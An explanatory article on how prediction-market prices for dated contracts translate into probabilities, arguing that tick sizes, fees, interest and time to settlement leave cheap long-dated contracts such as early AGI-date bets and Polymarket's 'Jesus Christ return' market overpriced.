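# Why cheap long-dated contracts are overpriced, and what this does to AGI dates read from prediction markets

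## What does the price of a dated contract say about probability?

A prediction market is an exchange on which people trade contracts about future events, such as the winner of an election or next month's inflation figure. The University of Iowa ran an early one for the 1988 US presidential election, but American regulation kept such markets small for a long time. Two exchanges, Kalshi and Polymarket, now supply most of the data. Kalshi got a federal licence in November 2020 and opened the following year. Polymarket settles its trades on a public blockchain, and *Whether Is Not When* (Fan, Sun and Zhao, 2026) counts 1.24 billion of them there up to September 2026. The prices also reach people who don't trade. In January 2026 Dow Jones announced that it would print Polymarket odds in its publications, including *The Wall Street Journal*.

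Many of these contracts have a deadline, and exchanges often list the same question with several deadlines. Readers can then treat the prices as a forecast of when something will happen. Some people do this for artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely, AI that can do most of the mental tasks people can. The forecast is only as reliable as the conversion from price to probability, which is least reliable when the price is close to zero.

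### Yes, No and the order book

The basic instrument is the binary contract, which pays $1 if a stated event happens and nothing otherwise. *Prediction Markets* (Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2004), an early survey of the field, called it a "winner-take-all" contract. Its Yes side pays the dollar if the event happens and its No side pays it if the event does not, so a Yes and a No together are always worth $1. The buyers, not the exchange, put up that dollar. On Polymarket, for instance, when one person offers 60 cents for Yes and another offers 40 cents for No, the exchange takes their combined dollar and gives the first a Yes and the second a No.

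This makes selling one side equivalent to buying the other. Suppose a trader thinks a contract at 3 cents is overpriced. She could sell Yes, which gives her 3 cents now but means she owes a dollar if the event happens. To guarantee that dollar, she has to deposit 97 cents of her own alongside the buyer's 3 cents. Or she could buy No at 97 cents. Either way she puts in 97 cents, loses all of it if the event happens, and gains 3 cents if it doesn't. According to Kalshi's *Order types*, a sell order is "under the hood" a purchase of the opposite side, and the exchange pays out $1 for every matching pair of Yes and No contracts that a trader ends up holding.

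Traders find each other through an order book, the list of offers that nobody has accepted yet. The bid is the highest price anyone is offering to pay for Yes, the ask is the lowest price at which anyone is offering to sell it, and the spread is the gap between them. Kalshi's *The Orderbook* gives an example with a Yes bid of 71 cents and a Yes ask of 74. The same offers amount to a No bid of 26 cents and a No ask of 29, because each No price is a dollar minus a Yes price.

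The trader who posts an offer and waits is the maker, and the trader who accepts it is the taker. A maker may get a better price but risks not trading at all. A taker trades at once but pays the spread, the gap between the best bid and the best offer. A "market maker", more narrowly, is a person or firm that posts offers on both sides as a business and lives off the spread. *Makers and Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026) describes a Kalshi contract on whether US consumer prices would rise by more than 0.3% in April 2025. Six days before the release, a taker could buy Yes at 32 cents or No at 72. No at 72 meant that somebody was bidding 28 cents for Yes, so the spread was 4 cents. Only $33.60 worth of Yes was available at 32 cents, and a larger buyer would have paid 33 for the rest. A trader who thought 32 cents was too much could have posted a bid of 30 for Yes instead, and No would then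 have been on offer at 70.

Kalshi's website displayed 28%, because the last trade was at 28 cents, although the midpoint between the bid and the ask was 30 cents. Polymarket displays the midpoint unless the spread is wider than 10 cents, in which case it displays the price of the last trade. The choice hardly matters for a contract in the middle of the price range, but it does for a very cheap one. If the bid is 1 cent and the ask is 5, Polymarket displays 3 cents, even though nobody has offered to buy or sell at that price.

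### From price to probability

Polymarket tells its users that a share at 25 cents means a 25% chance. The reasoning behind this is simple enough. Suppose that the true probability of the event is *q* and a trader buys Yes at a price *p*. With probability *q* she gains 1 − *p*, and with probability 1 − *q* she loses *p*, so on average she makes

*q*(1 − *p*) − (1 − *q*)*p* = *q* − *p*.

If *p* is below *q*, buying makes money on average, and if *p* is above *q*, selling does. Traders who know *q* and care only about average profit will keep buying or selling until *p* equals *q*. Economists call such traders risk neutral, and Wolfers and Zitzewitz assume risk neutrality when they read price as probability. They think this is reasonable for small stakes, except when the event changes how much people need money. For example, someone might reasonably pay 6 cents for a 5% chance of receiving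 a dollar during a depression.

Reading a price as a probability requires more than risk neutrality. Fan and colleagues add that this reading ignores the time value of money, which matters little for a contract that settles next week but much more for one that settles in 2035. *The Shape of Macroeconomic Beliefs* (2026), which turns Kalshi prices into forecasts of economic data, also lists fees, thin trading, spreads, market power and disagreement among traders as caveats. When traders disagree, the price need not equal their average belief. The reading can still be useful, but *q* − *p* can stay nonzero without anyone making a mistake, because closing the gap has costs that the formula leaves out.

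Checking whether prices match probabilities takes many contracts at the same price, because a single event with a 5% chance either happens or doesn't. *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays* (Moshrefi, 2026) defines calibration as the agreement between quoted prices and realized event frequencies. If prices are calibrated, about fifty of a thousand contracts at 5 cents should pay. The favorite-longshot bias, a term from the racetrack, is a failure of calibration in which bets on unlikely outcomes (longshots) return less per dollar than bets on likely ones (favorites). In an example from Bürgi and colleagues, if contracts at 5 cents pay only 3% of the time, their buyers lose 40% of their money on average.

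### Reading a ladder of dates

A single dated contract mixes two questions, whether the event will happen and when. A set of contracts that differ only in their date helps to separate them. Call such a set a contract ladder and each contract in it a rung. Here is an invented one, for some event that has not happened yet:

- before 2028: 10 cents
- before 2030: 40 cents
- before 2035: 80 cents

This is a cumulative ladder. Its rungs overlap, so all three pay if the event happens in 2027. If we treat the prices as probabilities for now, the chance that the event comes before 2028 is 10%. The chance that it comes before 2030 is 40%, which includes the 10%, so the chance that it comes in 2028 or 2029 is 40 − 10 = 30%. Likewise, the chance that it comes between 2030 and 2034 is 80 − 40 = 40%. The remaining 20% is the chance that it comes after the last deadline or never happens. These four numbers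 make up the implied distribution. The first, 10%, is the early tail, and the last, 20%, is the late tail.

The subtraction corresponds to a trade that anyone could make. Buying Yes on "before 2030" for 40 cents and No on "before 2028" for 90 cents costs $1.30. If the event happens before 2028, only the Yes pays a dollar. If it happens in 2030 or later, or never, only the No does. If it happens in 2028 or 2029, both do. The pair therefore always returns at least one dollar, and the other 30 cents is the price of a second dollar that is paid only if the event happens in those two years. By similar logic, a contract with a later deadline should never be cheaper than one with an earlier deadline. Across the Polymarket ladders that Fan and colleagues studied, the later contract was cheaper by more than 2 cents on just 0.6% of the daily readings.

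An exchange could also list the same question as an exclusive ladder, with rungs that cover separate periods, so that exactly one of them pays. Traders with the same beliefs would produce these prices:

| When the event happens | Cumulative ladder, by subtraction | Implied probability | Price on an exclusive ladder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2028 (early tail) | 10 | 10% | 10 cents |
| 2028 or 2029 | 40 − 10 | 30% | 30 cents |
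| 2030 to 2034 | 80 − 40 | 40% | 40 cents |
| 2035 or later, or never (late tail) | 100 − 80 | 20% | 20 cents |

No subtraction is necessary on the exclusive ladder. Its prices should add up to a dollar, because someone who bought Yes on every rung would collect exactly a dollar. The late tail has its own contract on this ladder. On the cumulative ladder, the equivalent is No on the last rung, which pays in the same circumstances and costs the same 20 cents.

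The method also works for quantities other than dates. Diercks, Katz and Wright (2026) apply it to interest rates in *Kalshi and the Rise of Macro Markets*. At one point in July 2025, the contract for a US federal funds rate above 4% that December cost 40 cents, and the one for a rate above 4.25% cost 22 cents. From the difference, they infer an 18% chance of a rate between the two.

Fan and colleagues give the example of a US strike on Iran. On February 21, 2026, the Polymarket contract on a strike by February 28 traded at 20 cents, the one for March 31 at 63 and the one for December 31 at 75. Subtraction gives a 20% chance of a strike in the coming week, 43% in March, 12% in the rest of the year and 25% later or never. The strike came on February 28. That does not show that 20 cents was the wrong price, since events with a 20% chance happen one time in five. Fan and colleagues also scored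 12,573 daily readings from 282 ladders on geopolitical conflicts. They found that only about an eighth of the information in the prices concerned when an event would happen, and the rest concerned whether it would. On days when a ladder gave the event less than a 20% chance of ever happening, its prices predicted the date less well than assuming that every day was equally likely. The ladders come from 45 underlying conflicts and one platform, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

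### Two cents in the middle and two cents at the end

Suppose something other than traders' beliefs adds 2 cents to a contract's price. If the "before 2030" contract trades at 40 cents when it should trade at 38, the median date (the date the event is equally likely to fall before or after) moves from early June 2031 to early April, assuming probability is spread evenly within each period. Two months is too small a difference to change anyone's plans. But if a contract trades at 3 cents when it should trade at 1, the extra 2 cents triples the implied probability, from 1% to 3%.

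A 40-cent contract with a 38% chance of winning and a 3-cent contract with a 1% chance are both overpriced by 2 percentage points, but buyers of the first lose 5% of their money on average and buyers of the second lose two thirds. For some purposes only the error in points matters. People who ask about tails, though, usually care about ratios, because they want to know whether an outcome is remote or merely unlikely. A chart of prices against outcomes can therefore look reassuring even when the cheap contracts on it are terrible purchases. Bürgi and colleagues illustrate this by comparing their 5-cent contract with one at 95 cents that wins 98% of the time. The 5-cent price is off by 2 points and buyers lose 40%, while the 95-cent price is off by 3 points and buyers earn about 3%.

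The late tail has the same weakness, but it is harder to see because the last contract in a cumulative ladder may not be cheap. If that contract trades at 97 cents, the late tail is the remaining 3 cents. If it should trade at 99 cents, the tail should be 1 cent, so the tail is three times too large.

Cheap contracts are also common: about a third of the 313,972 Kalshi prices that Bürgi and colleagues collected, counting both sides of every trade, were at 10 cents or less. Their quoted prices are often the least reliable. Diercks and colleagues warn that the outermost rungs of a ladder trade so little that their last price may be stale. When a rung had no trade on a given day, they had to carry over an older price. Using midpoints between bid and ask did not solve the problem, because spreads on tail outcomes are sometimes very wide. Diercks and colleagues build their distributions outward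 from the most likely outcome so that a bad price at the edge cannot distort the middle, but this does not establish what the probabilities at the edge should be.

Suppose a contract on AGI before some early date trades at 3 cents. The people trading it may think the chance is 3%. Or most of them may think it is 1%, and the price stays at 3 cents because the exchange allows only certain prices, because fees would cancel the profit from selling, because the seller's 97 cents could earn more elsewhere over the years until settlement, or because some buyers like long odds and will overpay for them. The price alone does not show how much of it reflects what traders believe.

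## How far do price steps and trading fees keep a price above zero?

An exchange's tick is the smallest step it allows between prices. Kalshi's tick used to be one cent in every market, according to its filings with its US regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). For example, Kalshi's *CFTC Regulation 40.6(a) Notification* (2022), which covers contracts on how strong a named storm will get, sets a one-cent tick and permits prices from 1 cent to 99 cents.

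Suppose a storm has one chance in a thousand of reaching category 5. Yes is then worth a tenth of a cent, but the lowest possible price is 1 cent. Anyone who buys Yes pays at least ten times what it is worth and loses at least 90% of the money on average. People who know the odds will sell at 1 cent but won't buy, so the order book fills with offers to sell at that price and has no bids.

The number on the website then depends on whether the site shows the last trade, as Kalshi's did in the inflation example, or the midpoint, as Polymarket's usually does. A site that shows the last trade will display 1% if the last buyer paid 1 cent, or 4% if the last buyer paid 4 cents a month ago and nobody has bought since. A site that shows the midpoint, and counts a missing bid as zero, will display 0.5%. All of these are above the true 0.1%. The order book shows only that somebody is willing to sell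 at 1 cent and nobody is willing to buy, so traders probably think the chance is below 1%, possibly far below.

The same limit applies at the top of the price range. If Yes can't go above 99 cents, No can't go below 1 cent, so a cumulative ladder must leave at least a 1% chance that the event won't happen by the last deadline, however sure traders are that it will.

A one-cent tick always adds less than a cent to the price, though, because there is always an allowed price less than a cent above the true value. If a contract is worth 1.4 cents, sellers will ask for 2, which adds 0.6 cents. So the tick can raise 0.1% to 1%, but not 1% to 3%, because traders who thought a 3-cent contract was worth 1 cent could offer it at 2.

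### The one-cent rule is no longer general

Kalshi has since stopped using a one-cent price step on every market. In an undated notice to programmers, Kalshi said that all markets still used one-cent steps, but that it would introduce smaller ones to price events more accurately when their likelihood is close to 0% or 100%. By April 17, 2026, there were three price grids, according to Kalshi's *Fixed-Point Migration* (2026). One used a one-cent step throughout, and another used a tenth of a cent throughout. The third used a tenth of a cent below 10 cents and above 90 cents, and a full cent in between.

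Under its rules of November 25, 2026, Kalshi now sets the price grid market by market, with steps of 1, 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 or 0.01 cents (Kalshi 2026). Many grids have finer steps near 0 and 100 cents than in the middle, and most of these switch at 10 and 90 cents. The grid for "combo" contracts, which bundle several events together, has steps of 0.01 cents below 1 cent and above 99 cents. For the storm with a 0.1% chance, the lowest possible price is five times too high with steps of 0.5 cents and twice too high with steps of 0.2 cents. With steps of 0.1 cents or less, Yes can trade at the 0.1 cents it is worth.

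Some Kalshi contracts now have a floor of 1 cent and others don't, and Kalshi can change a market's grid during trading. How to read an old price therefore depends on the grid at the time. On a one-cent grid, a price of 1 cent could mean almost any probability from zero to about 1%. The same price on a finer grid is informative, because sellers could have asked for less and didn't.

Polymarket also has a variable tick. Its *Get tick size by path parameter* page gives one cent as an example, but the tick changes when a price approaches 0 or 1. The example in Polymarket's documentation is a change from 1 cent to 0.1 cents. PolySimulator, an outside service that relays Polymarket's prices, puts the thresholds at 4 cents and 96 cents. If this is right, a Polymarket contract at 3 cents already trades in steps of 0.1 cents, so the tick explains almost nothing about its price.

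Finer steps allow a lower price but don't guarantee that anyone will offer it. Prediction markets are not the only ones to have tried them. In early 2026, CME Group, which runs several American futures exchanges, introduced smaller ticks for cheap options on stock indexes. It then compared a week in August 2026 with the corresponding week a year earlier. Among options that expired the same day, these were the average spreads, in index points:

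| Price of the option | August 2025 | August 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 points | 0.08 | 0.07 | −12.5% |
| 5 to 20 points | 0.40 | 0.31 | −22.5% |
| 20 to 100 points | 2.36 | 0.78 | −67% |

CME credits the new ticks for all of this, but the table fits that explanation poorly. The spread narrowed least in the cheapest options, which the finer ticks were meant to help, and most in the expensive ones, for which CME had kept the wider ticks. Something else must have changed between the two Augusts, perhaps market volatility or the number of firms quoting prices. The comparison also has no control group, and CME was judging its own reform. At best it suggests that finer ticks made cheap options slightly cheaper to trade. It can't show whether their prices became more accurate, since an option has no true probability to check against.

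### A fee that shrinks with the price

Fees could do what the tick can't, and hold up a price by several cents, if they were large enough to eat the seller's profit. On the two main exchanges they are not. A taker on Kalshi pays

fee = 0.07 × *C* × *P* × (1 − *P*),

where *C* is the number of contracts and *P* is the price in dollars. The total is rounded up to the next cent. The formula comes from a schedule that Kalshi filed with the CFTC around 2022. It still seems to apply: 0xinsider, a site that covers prediction markets, reports the same amounts from the schedule of February 5, 2026.

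Polymarket came to fees later. Dune, a company that analyzes blockchain data, dates the first taker fees there to January 7, 2026, and a help page from that month, Polymarket's *Maker Rebates Program*, mentions them only for contracts on the price of cryptocurrencies over 15 minutes. Polymarket then extended fees to most other subjects, with a formula that now has the same shape as Kalshi's but a different rate for each subject. Until November 20, 2026, Polymarket charged 0.04 for technology, the natural category for a contract about AI, and 0.07 for cryptocurrency. Its newer schedule raises technology to 0.05 and cuts economics from 0.05 to 0.01, while geopolitics remains free. This is what a taker pays for 100 contracts under Kalshi's formula and under Polymarket's current rate for technology:

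| Price | Cost of 100 Yes | Kalshi fee | Share of cost | Polymarket fee | Share of cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 cent | $1 | $0.07 | 7% | $0.05 | 5% |
| 5 cents | $5 | $0.34 | 6.8% | $0.24 | 4.8% |
| 10 cents | $10 | $0.63 | 6.3% | $0.45 | 4.5% |
| 50 cents | $50 | $1.75 | 3.5% | $1.25 | 2.5% |

In dollars, the fee is highest at a price of 50 cents and falls toward zero as the price nears $0 or $1. As a share of what the buyer pays, it is highest for the cheapest contracts, but it levels off at about 7% on Kalshi and 5% on Polymarket.

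The seller matters more here, because overpricing lasts only if selling doesn't pay. A trader who sells Yes at 1 cent (by buying No at 99) also pays 0.07 cents on Kalshi. That is a tiny fraction of the 99 cents she puts up but 7% of the cent she hopes to earn. If the event has a true chance *q*, she makes on average

*p* − *q* − 0.07*p*(1 − *p*)

per contract. When the event is impossible, *q* is zero and this is positive at every price, so she keeps about 93% of whatever she sells for. A proportional fee can't hold the price of an impossible event above zero. For a contract at 3 cents, the fee is 0.2 cents, so selling pays on average if the true chance is below 2.8%. Buying pays if it is above 3.2%. Traders whose estimates lie in between will leave the contract alone, and the price could be off by 0.2 cents in either direction without giving anyone a reason to correct it.

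Makers, who post offers and wait for someone to accept them, pay lower fees than takers or none. Kalshi charged only takers in 2022. It now charges makers too in some markets, and NexusFi, a trading website, gives their rate as 1.75%, a quarter of the taker rate. On Polymarket makers pay nothing, and large ones receive part of the takers' fees. These rebates begin at $200,000 of weighted volume over 30 days, according to Polymarket's *Maker Rebates*. A seller who is willing to wait for a buyer can therefore avoid most of an already small fee.

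### When rounding takes the whole cent

The formula understates the cost of very small trades. It gives a fee of 0.07 cents on a single contract at 1 cent, but Kalshi's old schedule rounded this up to a full cent, so the buyer paid 2 cents in total. The seller fared worse, because the fee equaled the most she could earn. Selling fourteen contracts at 1 cent also incurred a one-cent fee, which is close to what the formula gives for a trade of that size.

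Under Kalshi's current rules, most members still hold balances in whole cents. Kalshi's *Fee Rounding* gives an example in which a purchase for 5.5 cents carries a fee of about 0.36 cents and the balance drops by 6 cents. The extra 0.14 cents is a rounding fee. When an order trades in several pieces, Kalshi adds up the rounding fees and refunds them in whole cents, so that the total is close to the fee for one large trade. The refund doesn't help someone who sells one contract at 1 cent. She pays 99 cents for the No plus a fee of 0.07 cents, and Kalshi rounds the total up to a dollar. The No pays out at most a dollar, so she can't profit. Kalshi's "direct" members hold balances in hundredths of a cent and would pay 99.07 cents for the same contract.

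Polymarket rounds its fees to a thousandth of a cent, so at a price of 1 cent the fee adds about 5% whether a trader buys one share or a hundred. The smallest trades near zero may carry no fee.

Rounding could deter people who trade one or two contracts for fun. It can't keep a price high for long, because one person with $100 can sell a hundred contracts at 1 cent and pay 7 cents in fees. Fixed charges also matter less on larger trades. The 2022 schedule included $2 for each withdrawal to a bank account. To earn that back, a trader would have needed to sell about 215 contracts on an impossible event at 1 cent, and put up about $213.

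How a fee varies with price can matter more than its rate. *Polymarket Fee Rollout*, by Pine Analytics, explains that Polymarket used different fee curves for different subjects earlier in 2026. The formula for economics and weather had an exponent of 0.5, which made the curve flatter and kept fees relatively high for very cheap and very expensive contracts. Suppose, for illustration, that the fee at price *p* is 3% of the square root of *p*(1 − *p*). The fee is then 1.5 cents at a price of 50 cents, and 0.095 cents, or 95% of the price, at a tenth of a cent. That is nearly prohibitive for a buyer, but someone selling a contract on an impossible event still makes money at any price above about 0.09 cents, so the fee explains less than a tenth of a cent of the contract's price.

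### Fees on trades and fees on winnings

These break-even prices show how far a price could drift before anyone had a reason to correct it, but not in which direction. Fees discourage buyers as well as sellers, and if they discourage buyers more, the price of a longshot should fall.

Whelan (2023), in *How Do Prediction Market Fees Affect Prices and Participants?*, worked this out with a model. His traders disagree about the probability of an event, but their beliefs are spread evenly around the truth. They dislike risk in a particular way (economists call it log utility), which makes each of them bet a share of their wealth that grows with their disagreement with the price. Without fees, the price equals the true probability. Whelan then adds four kinds of fee and recalculates the price:

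- With a flat fee of 1 cent on every contract, the price of a very unlikely event falls to about 15% below its true probability.
- With Kalshi's formula, it falls by at most about 3%.
- With a 7% commission on winnings, the price is again too low, by slightly less than under Kalshi's formula.
- With a fee that has the same shape as Kalshi's but twice the rate, charged only to winners, the price is too high by a similar amount.

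In three of the four cases, fees make longshots too cheap. The flat one-cent fee doubles the cost of a 1-cent contract but adds only about 1% to the cost of the No at 99 cents, so buyers of Yes cut back more than sellers do, and the price falls until the two sides match again. The last fee raises the price instead, because a winning buyer of a longshot gives up a tiny percentage of her winnings while a winning seller gives up almost 14% of hers, so sellers cut back more. Even then, an event with a 1% chance would trade at about 1.03 cents.

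In the model, buyers of contracts on the least likely events still lose about a quarter of their money under the flat fee, even though the price is below the true probability, because they pay the fee on top of the price. Under Kalshi's formula they lose about 3.5%. Whelan describes this pattern in returns after fees as a form of favorite-longshot bias. But buyers can lose money after fees even when the price is accurate or too low, so these losses don't prove that the price overstates the probability.

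In Whelan's model, a flat fee keeps out everyone whose belief is within one fee of the price, and these are the people closest to the truth. The price stays accurate only because Whelan assumes that the errors of the remaining optimists and pessimists cancel out. His calculations also assume that nobody's estimate is more than about twice the true probability of an unlikely event. People disagree about AGI far more than that, and there is no particular reason to expect their errors to be symmetric. If they aren't, the price would be wrong even without fees, so the fees would not be the cause.

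### Fees that do create a floor

Some platforms' fees hurt sellers of cheap contracts much more. InGame (2026), which compares the platforms, reports that Robinhood charged a flat 2 cents per contract as of late August 2026. If that is the only charge, someone who sells Yes at 2 cents through Robinhood earns nothing even when the event is impossible. On the ForecastEx exchange, Yes and No together cost $1.01, according to DeFi Rate's *Prediction Market Fees*. When Yes costs 1 cent there, No costs $1, so nobody can profit from buying No.

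The clearest historical example is PredictIt, an older exchange for bets on American politics. The rates usually quoted for it are 10% of the profit on a winning contract and 5% of any money withdrawn. Take a trader who deposits 1 − *p* dollars, buys No on an impossible event at that price and withdraws everything once the contract pays. She wins a dollar, pays 0.1*p* on her profit, and then loses 5% of what remains. To come out ahead, she needs

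0.95 × (1 − 0.1*p*) > 1 − *p*,

which holds only when *p* is above 5.5 cents. On a one-cent grid, the lowest price at which she makes money is 6 cents. At 5 cents she puts in 95 cents and takes out about 94.5, although she was certain to be right. If the rates are correct, an impossible event could have stayed at 5 cents without anyone having a reason to deposit money and sell it.

The withdrawal fee accounts for nearly all of the 6-cent floor. It applies to the whole dollar, most of which is the seller's own deposit, while a buyer whose Yes loses has nothing to withdraw. The fee matters less to a trader who keeps her money on the site. If she plans to withdraw eventually anyway, she pays the same 5% whether she sells the contract or leaves the money idle, so selling is profitable at any price. A newcomer could spread the fee over several trades. Selling contracts on six impossible events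 at 1 cent each, one after another, would cover it. The 6-cent floor therefore applies to traders who deposit new money, make one trade and withdraw. It should erode when traders can reuse their money quickly.

Here is the lowest whole-cent price at which it pays to sell an impossible event, ignoring the time until settlement:

| Rules | Fees on a sale at 1 cent | Lowest price that pays |
|---|---|---|
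| Kalshi's formula, 100 contracts | 0.07 cents per contract | 1 cent |
| Kalshi, one contract, balance in whole cents | 1 cent | 2 cents |
| Polymarket, technology | 0.05 cents per contract | 1 cent |
| ForecastEx, Yes and No cost $1.01 | 1 cent | 2 cents |
| Robinhood, flat fee | 2 cents | 3 cents |
| PredictIt, one trade and then withdrawal | about 5 cents | 6 cents |

Where Kalshi and Polymarket allow finer price steps, selling a hundred contracts is profitable at prices well below 1 cent. The higher figures also assume that everyone pays the same fee. If one trader pays 2 cents per contract and another on the same order book pays 0.07 cents, the second can still push the price down.

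### How much of a 3-cent price is left

The contract from the previous section trades at 3 cents when it is worth 1. Someone who sells a hundred of them on Kalshi collects $3.00, pays 21 cents in fees and pays out $1.00 on average. Her average profit is $1.79, so the fee takes only about a tenth of the $2.00 she would make without it.

Price steps and fees can hold this contract above 1 cent, but they can't explain a price of 3 cents on an event that traders consider nearly impossible. After the fee, selling is profitable at any price above roughly 1.08 cents. The lowest profitable asking price is therefore 2 cents if prices move in whole cents, and 1.1 cents if they move in tenths of a cent. On Kalshi and Polymarket today, steps and fees together could thus account for up to a cent of the excess with whole-cent steps, and one or two tenths of a cent with the smaller steps.

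Contracts do trade at 1 to 3 cents, at least close to settlement, which would be rare if ticks and fees were a serious obstacle. PolySimulator warns its users that Polymarket's five-minute cryptocurrency contracts spend much of their last minute below 4 cents or above 96. Cheap contracts are also common in the Kalshi data of Bürgi and colleagues, but their count covers all prices up to 10 cents and doesn't separate out those from 1 to 3. Neither finding is much evidence about contracts with years to run. A five-minute contract gets to 2 cents because time has almost run out and the outcome is nearly certain, and an AGI contract for the 2030s hasn't reached that stage.

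The minimum price step and the fee schedule don't depend on the settlement date. If a contract that settles tonight can fall to 1 cent while an equally unlikely one that settles in 2035 stays at 3, the difference must come from something that depends on the time to settlement. Even at 1 cent, a seller on Kalshi who turns out to be right makes about 0.93 cents after the fee on 99 cents of her own money, which is a good return overnight but a very poor one over nine years.

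## Why do so few traders sell a cheap contract that runs for years?

Suppose a trader is sure that some event won't happen in the next three years, and Yes trades at 3 cents. She can buy No at 97 cents and collect a dollar when the contract settles. Her gain is 3.1%, or about 1% a year. In an account that pays 4% a year, the same 97 cents would grow to $1.09 over three years, so she would earn less by betting than by leaving her money in the bank, even though she is right about the event.

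### The prices at which nobody wants to trade

The lowest price at which she will sell depends on the discount factor, *D*, the value today of a dollar that arrives at settlement. If money earns a yearly rate *r* for *T* years, *D* is 1/(1 + *r*)^*T*. As before, *p* is the price of Yes and *q* is the chance of the event, here as the trader estimates it.

Buying Yes costs *p* now and brings a dollar with probability *q*. That prospect is worth *qD* today, so she buys Yes only if

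*p* < *qD*.

Buying No costs 1 − *p* and brings a dollar with probability 1 − *q*, which is worth (1 − *q*)*D* today. She buys No only if 1 − *p* is less than that, or

*p* > 1 − (1 − *q*)*D*.

She would rather keep her money at any price between *qD* and 1 − (1 − *q*)*D*. This range is 1 − *D* wide, whatever she believes. Her estimate *q* splits it into a lower part that is *q*(1 − *D*) wide and an upper part that is (1 − *q*)(1 − *D*) wide, so when *q* is small, nearly all of the range lies above her estimate.

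In early December 2026, a contract on something happening before 2030 had about 3.08 years to run. At 4% a year, *D* is about 0.886 and the range is 11.4 cents wide. Someone who believes the chance is 2% will buy Yes below 1.8 cents and buy No only if Yes trades above 13.2 cents. She has no reason to trade when the price is up to 11 cents above her estimate, but only up to 0.2 cents below it. For someone who believes the chance is 98%, the range runs from 86.8 to 98.2 cents, almost all of it below the estimate. For someone who believes it is 50%, the range extends 5.7 cents on each side.

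The contract from the earlier sections trades at 3 cents but is worth 1 cent. Selling it earns more than a 4% annual return elsewhere only if it settles within about six months.

This calculation assumes that the trader cares only about her average profit, pays no fees, earns nothing on the money behind her position, and could get a safe 4% elsewhere for the whole period. It also assumes that both sides wait until the deadline to be paid. But Yes can pay as soon as the event happens, so the bottom of the range is somewhere between *qD* and *q*. No can't pay before the deadline, so the top of the range doesn't change.

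She could also get out early by selling her No to someone else, but this helps only if the price falls fast enough. For an impossible event, the top of the range is 11.4 cents with 3.08 years left, 7.5 cents with two years left and 3.8 cents with one. If she sells the contract at the top of the range and the price then follows it down, she earns exactly the 4% she could have had anyway, and she earns more only if the price falls faster. Because the top of the range falls as the deadline nears, the scope for overpricing should shrink too. Page and Clemen (2013) tested this prediction on real prices.

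Sellers stay away within this range, but somebody still has to buy. A buyer who thinks the same way would pay 10 cents only if she believed the chance was above 11.3%. Any other buyer at that price must enjoy long odds or hope to resell at a higher price.

### The return of Jesus Christ

Polymarket lists contracts on whether Jesus Christ will return by the end of the year. They make a useful test because hardly anyone who trades them can think the chance is several percent, yet the price has repeatedly been that high. The contract for 2025 peaked at around 3.3 cents in May and stood at 2 cents in mid-July, according to BitPinas' *Will Jesus Christ Return in 2025?* (2025). People had placed about $3.3 million on it, and it settled No. No buyers made an annual gain of 5.5%, according to the headline of Bloomberg's *Bet Against Christ's Return Pays 5.5% Annual Gain on Polymarket* (2026).

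The contract for 2026 traded at about 1.8 cents on January 3 and about 4 cents on February 6, as Cryptonewz (2026) reported. On June 12 it was at 2.1 cents, according to CryptoSlate's *Will Jesus Christ return before 2027?*. Here is what a buyer of No would have earned from each date, next to the highest price at which nobody would sell an impossible event if cash pays 4%:

| Date | Price of Yes | Yearly return on No | Top of the range at 4% |
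|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-July 2025 | 2 cents | 4.5% | 1.8 cents |
| January 3, 2026 | 1.8 cents | 1.8% | 3.8 cents |
| February 6, 2026 | 4 cents | 4.6% | 3.5 cents |
| June 12, 2026 | 2.1 cents | 3.9% | 2.1 cents |

On three of the four dates, betting against the Second Coming paid about what cash did. PBS's *What Prediction Markets Don't Want You to Know* reports that insiders call the contract the "Jesus bond" for this reason. The price mostly fits the idea that sellers demand the going rate of interest and stop selling when they can't get it. But in January, people were buying No for a return of 1.8%, perhaps because their money was already sitting on Polymarket and earning nothing. The price of Yes then more than doubled, leaving them with a paper loss of 2.2 cents on every 98.2 cents they had put in.

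Neyman (2025), in *Will Jesus Christ return in an election year?*, suggests that traders may buy Yes without thinking the event is likely. Suppose Polymarket listed a contract certain to settle No at the end of the year. Traders who hold No might need their cash sooner, for example to bet on an election. They can get it by selling their No, or by buying Yes and redeeming the pair for cash. Either way, they push up the price of Yes. So someone who expects cash on Polymarket to become scarce can buy Yes at 3 cents and hope to sell it at 6. As long as people disagree about how scarce cash will be, Yes can trade above zero even when the event is impossible.

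Neyman also points out that moving money into Polymarket required cryptocurrency and took a few days, and that Americans weren't allowed to do it. The relevant interest rate was therefore the return users could earn on money already on Polymarket, which may be well above the rate at a bank.

Some of the price might come from genuine belief, from people buying as a joke, or from doubt about the ruling, since Polymarket settles the contract on "a consensus of credible sources" and, as BitPinas notes, does not define "credible". These can't account for much, because they don't explain why the price stays so close to the going rate of interest. With three years to run, the same contract could reach 11 cents before selling it earned more than an account paying 4%, but only if there were buyers at that price.

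### Interest on the money behind a position

An exchange can shrink the range by paying interest on open positions. A trader then gives up only the difference between what her money could earn elsewhere and what the exchange pays.

Kalshi currently pays 3.5% a year on cash and on open positions, including the collateral behind them. It values positions at the last traded price. To earn interest, members must be in the United States and keep an average balance of at least $250, counting cash and positions together. Kalshi doesn't limit the interest to particular markets, so contracts on AGI qualify. The rate can change at any time, and it was 4.05% when Kalshi introduced the interest in October 2024. A fall in the rate matters little if other interest rates fall with it.

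Polymarket pays a 4% "holding reward" on markets that it selects. It says the reward is meant to keep long-term prices accurate. In March 2026 thirteen markets qualified, all about elections, national leaders or a ceasefire in Ukraine. None concerned AGI or the return of Jesus Christ. The rate was still 4% in May, according to the Polymarket Guide. Unless Polymarket has since added AGI markets, someone who bets against an early AGI date there gives up the full return she could earn on her money elsewhere.

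These are the ranges for a contract with 3.08 years to run, if cash elsewhere pays 4%:

| Believed chance | Exchange pays nothing | Exchange pays 3.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 to 11.4 cents | 0 to 1.5 cents |
| 2% | 1.8 to 13.2 cents | 2.0 to 3.5 cents |
| 10% | 8.9 to 20.2 cents | 9.8 to 11.4 cents |
| 98% | 86.8 to 98.2 cents | 96.5 to 98.0 cents |

The wait for settlement therefore explains very little of why so few traders sell these contracts on Kalshi. With interest, selling the 3-cent contract that is worth 1 cent is profitable even if it takes four years to settle, compared with six months without interest. A member who would have left her money on Kalshi anyway gives up no interest by selling, because idle cash there earns the same 3.5% as cash held against a contract.

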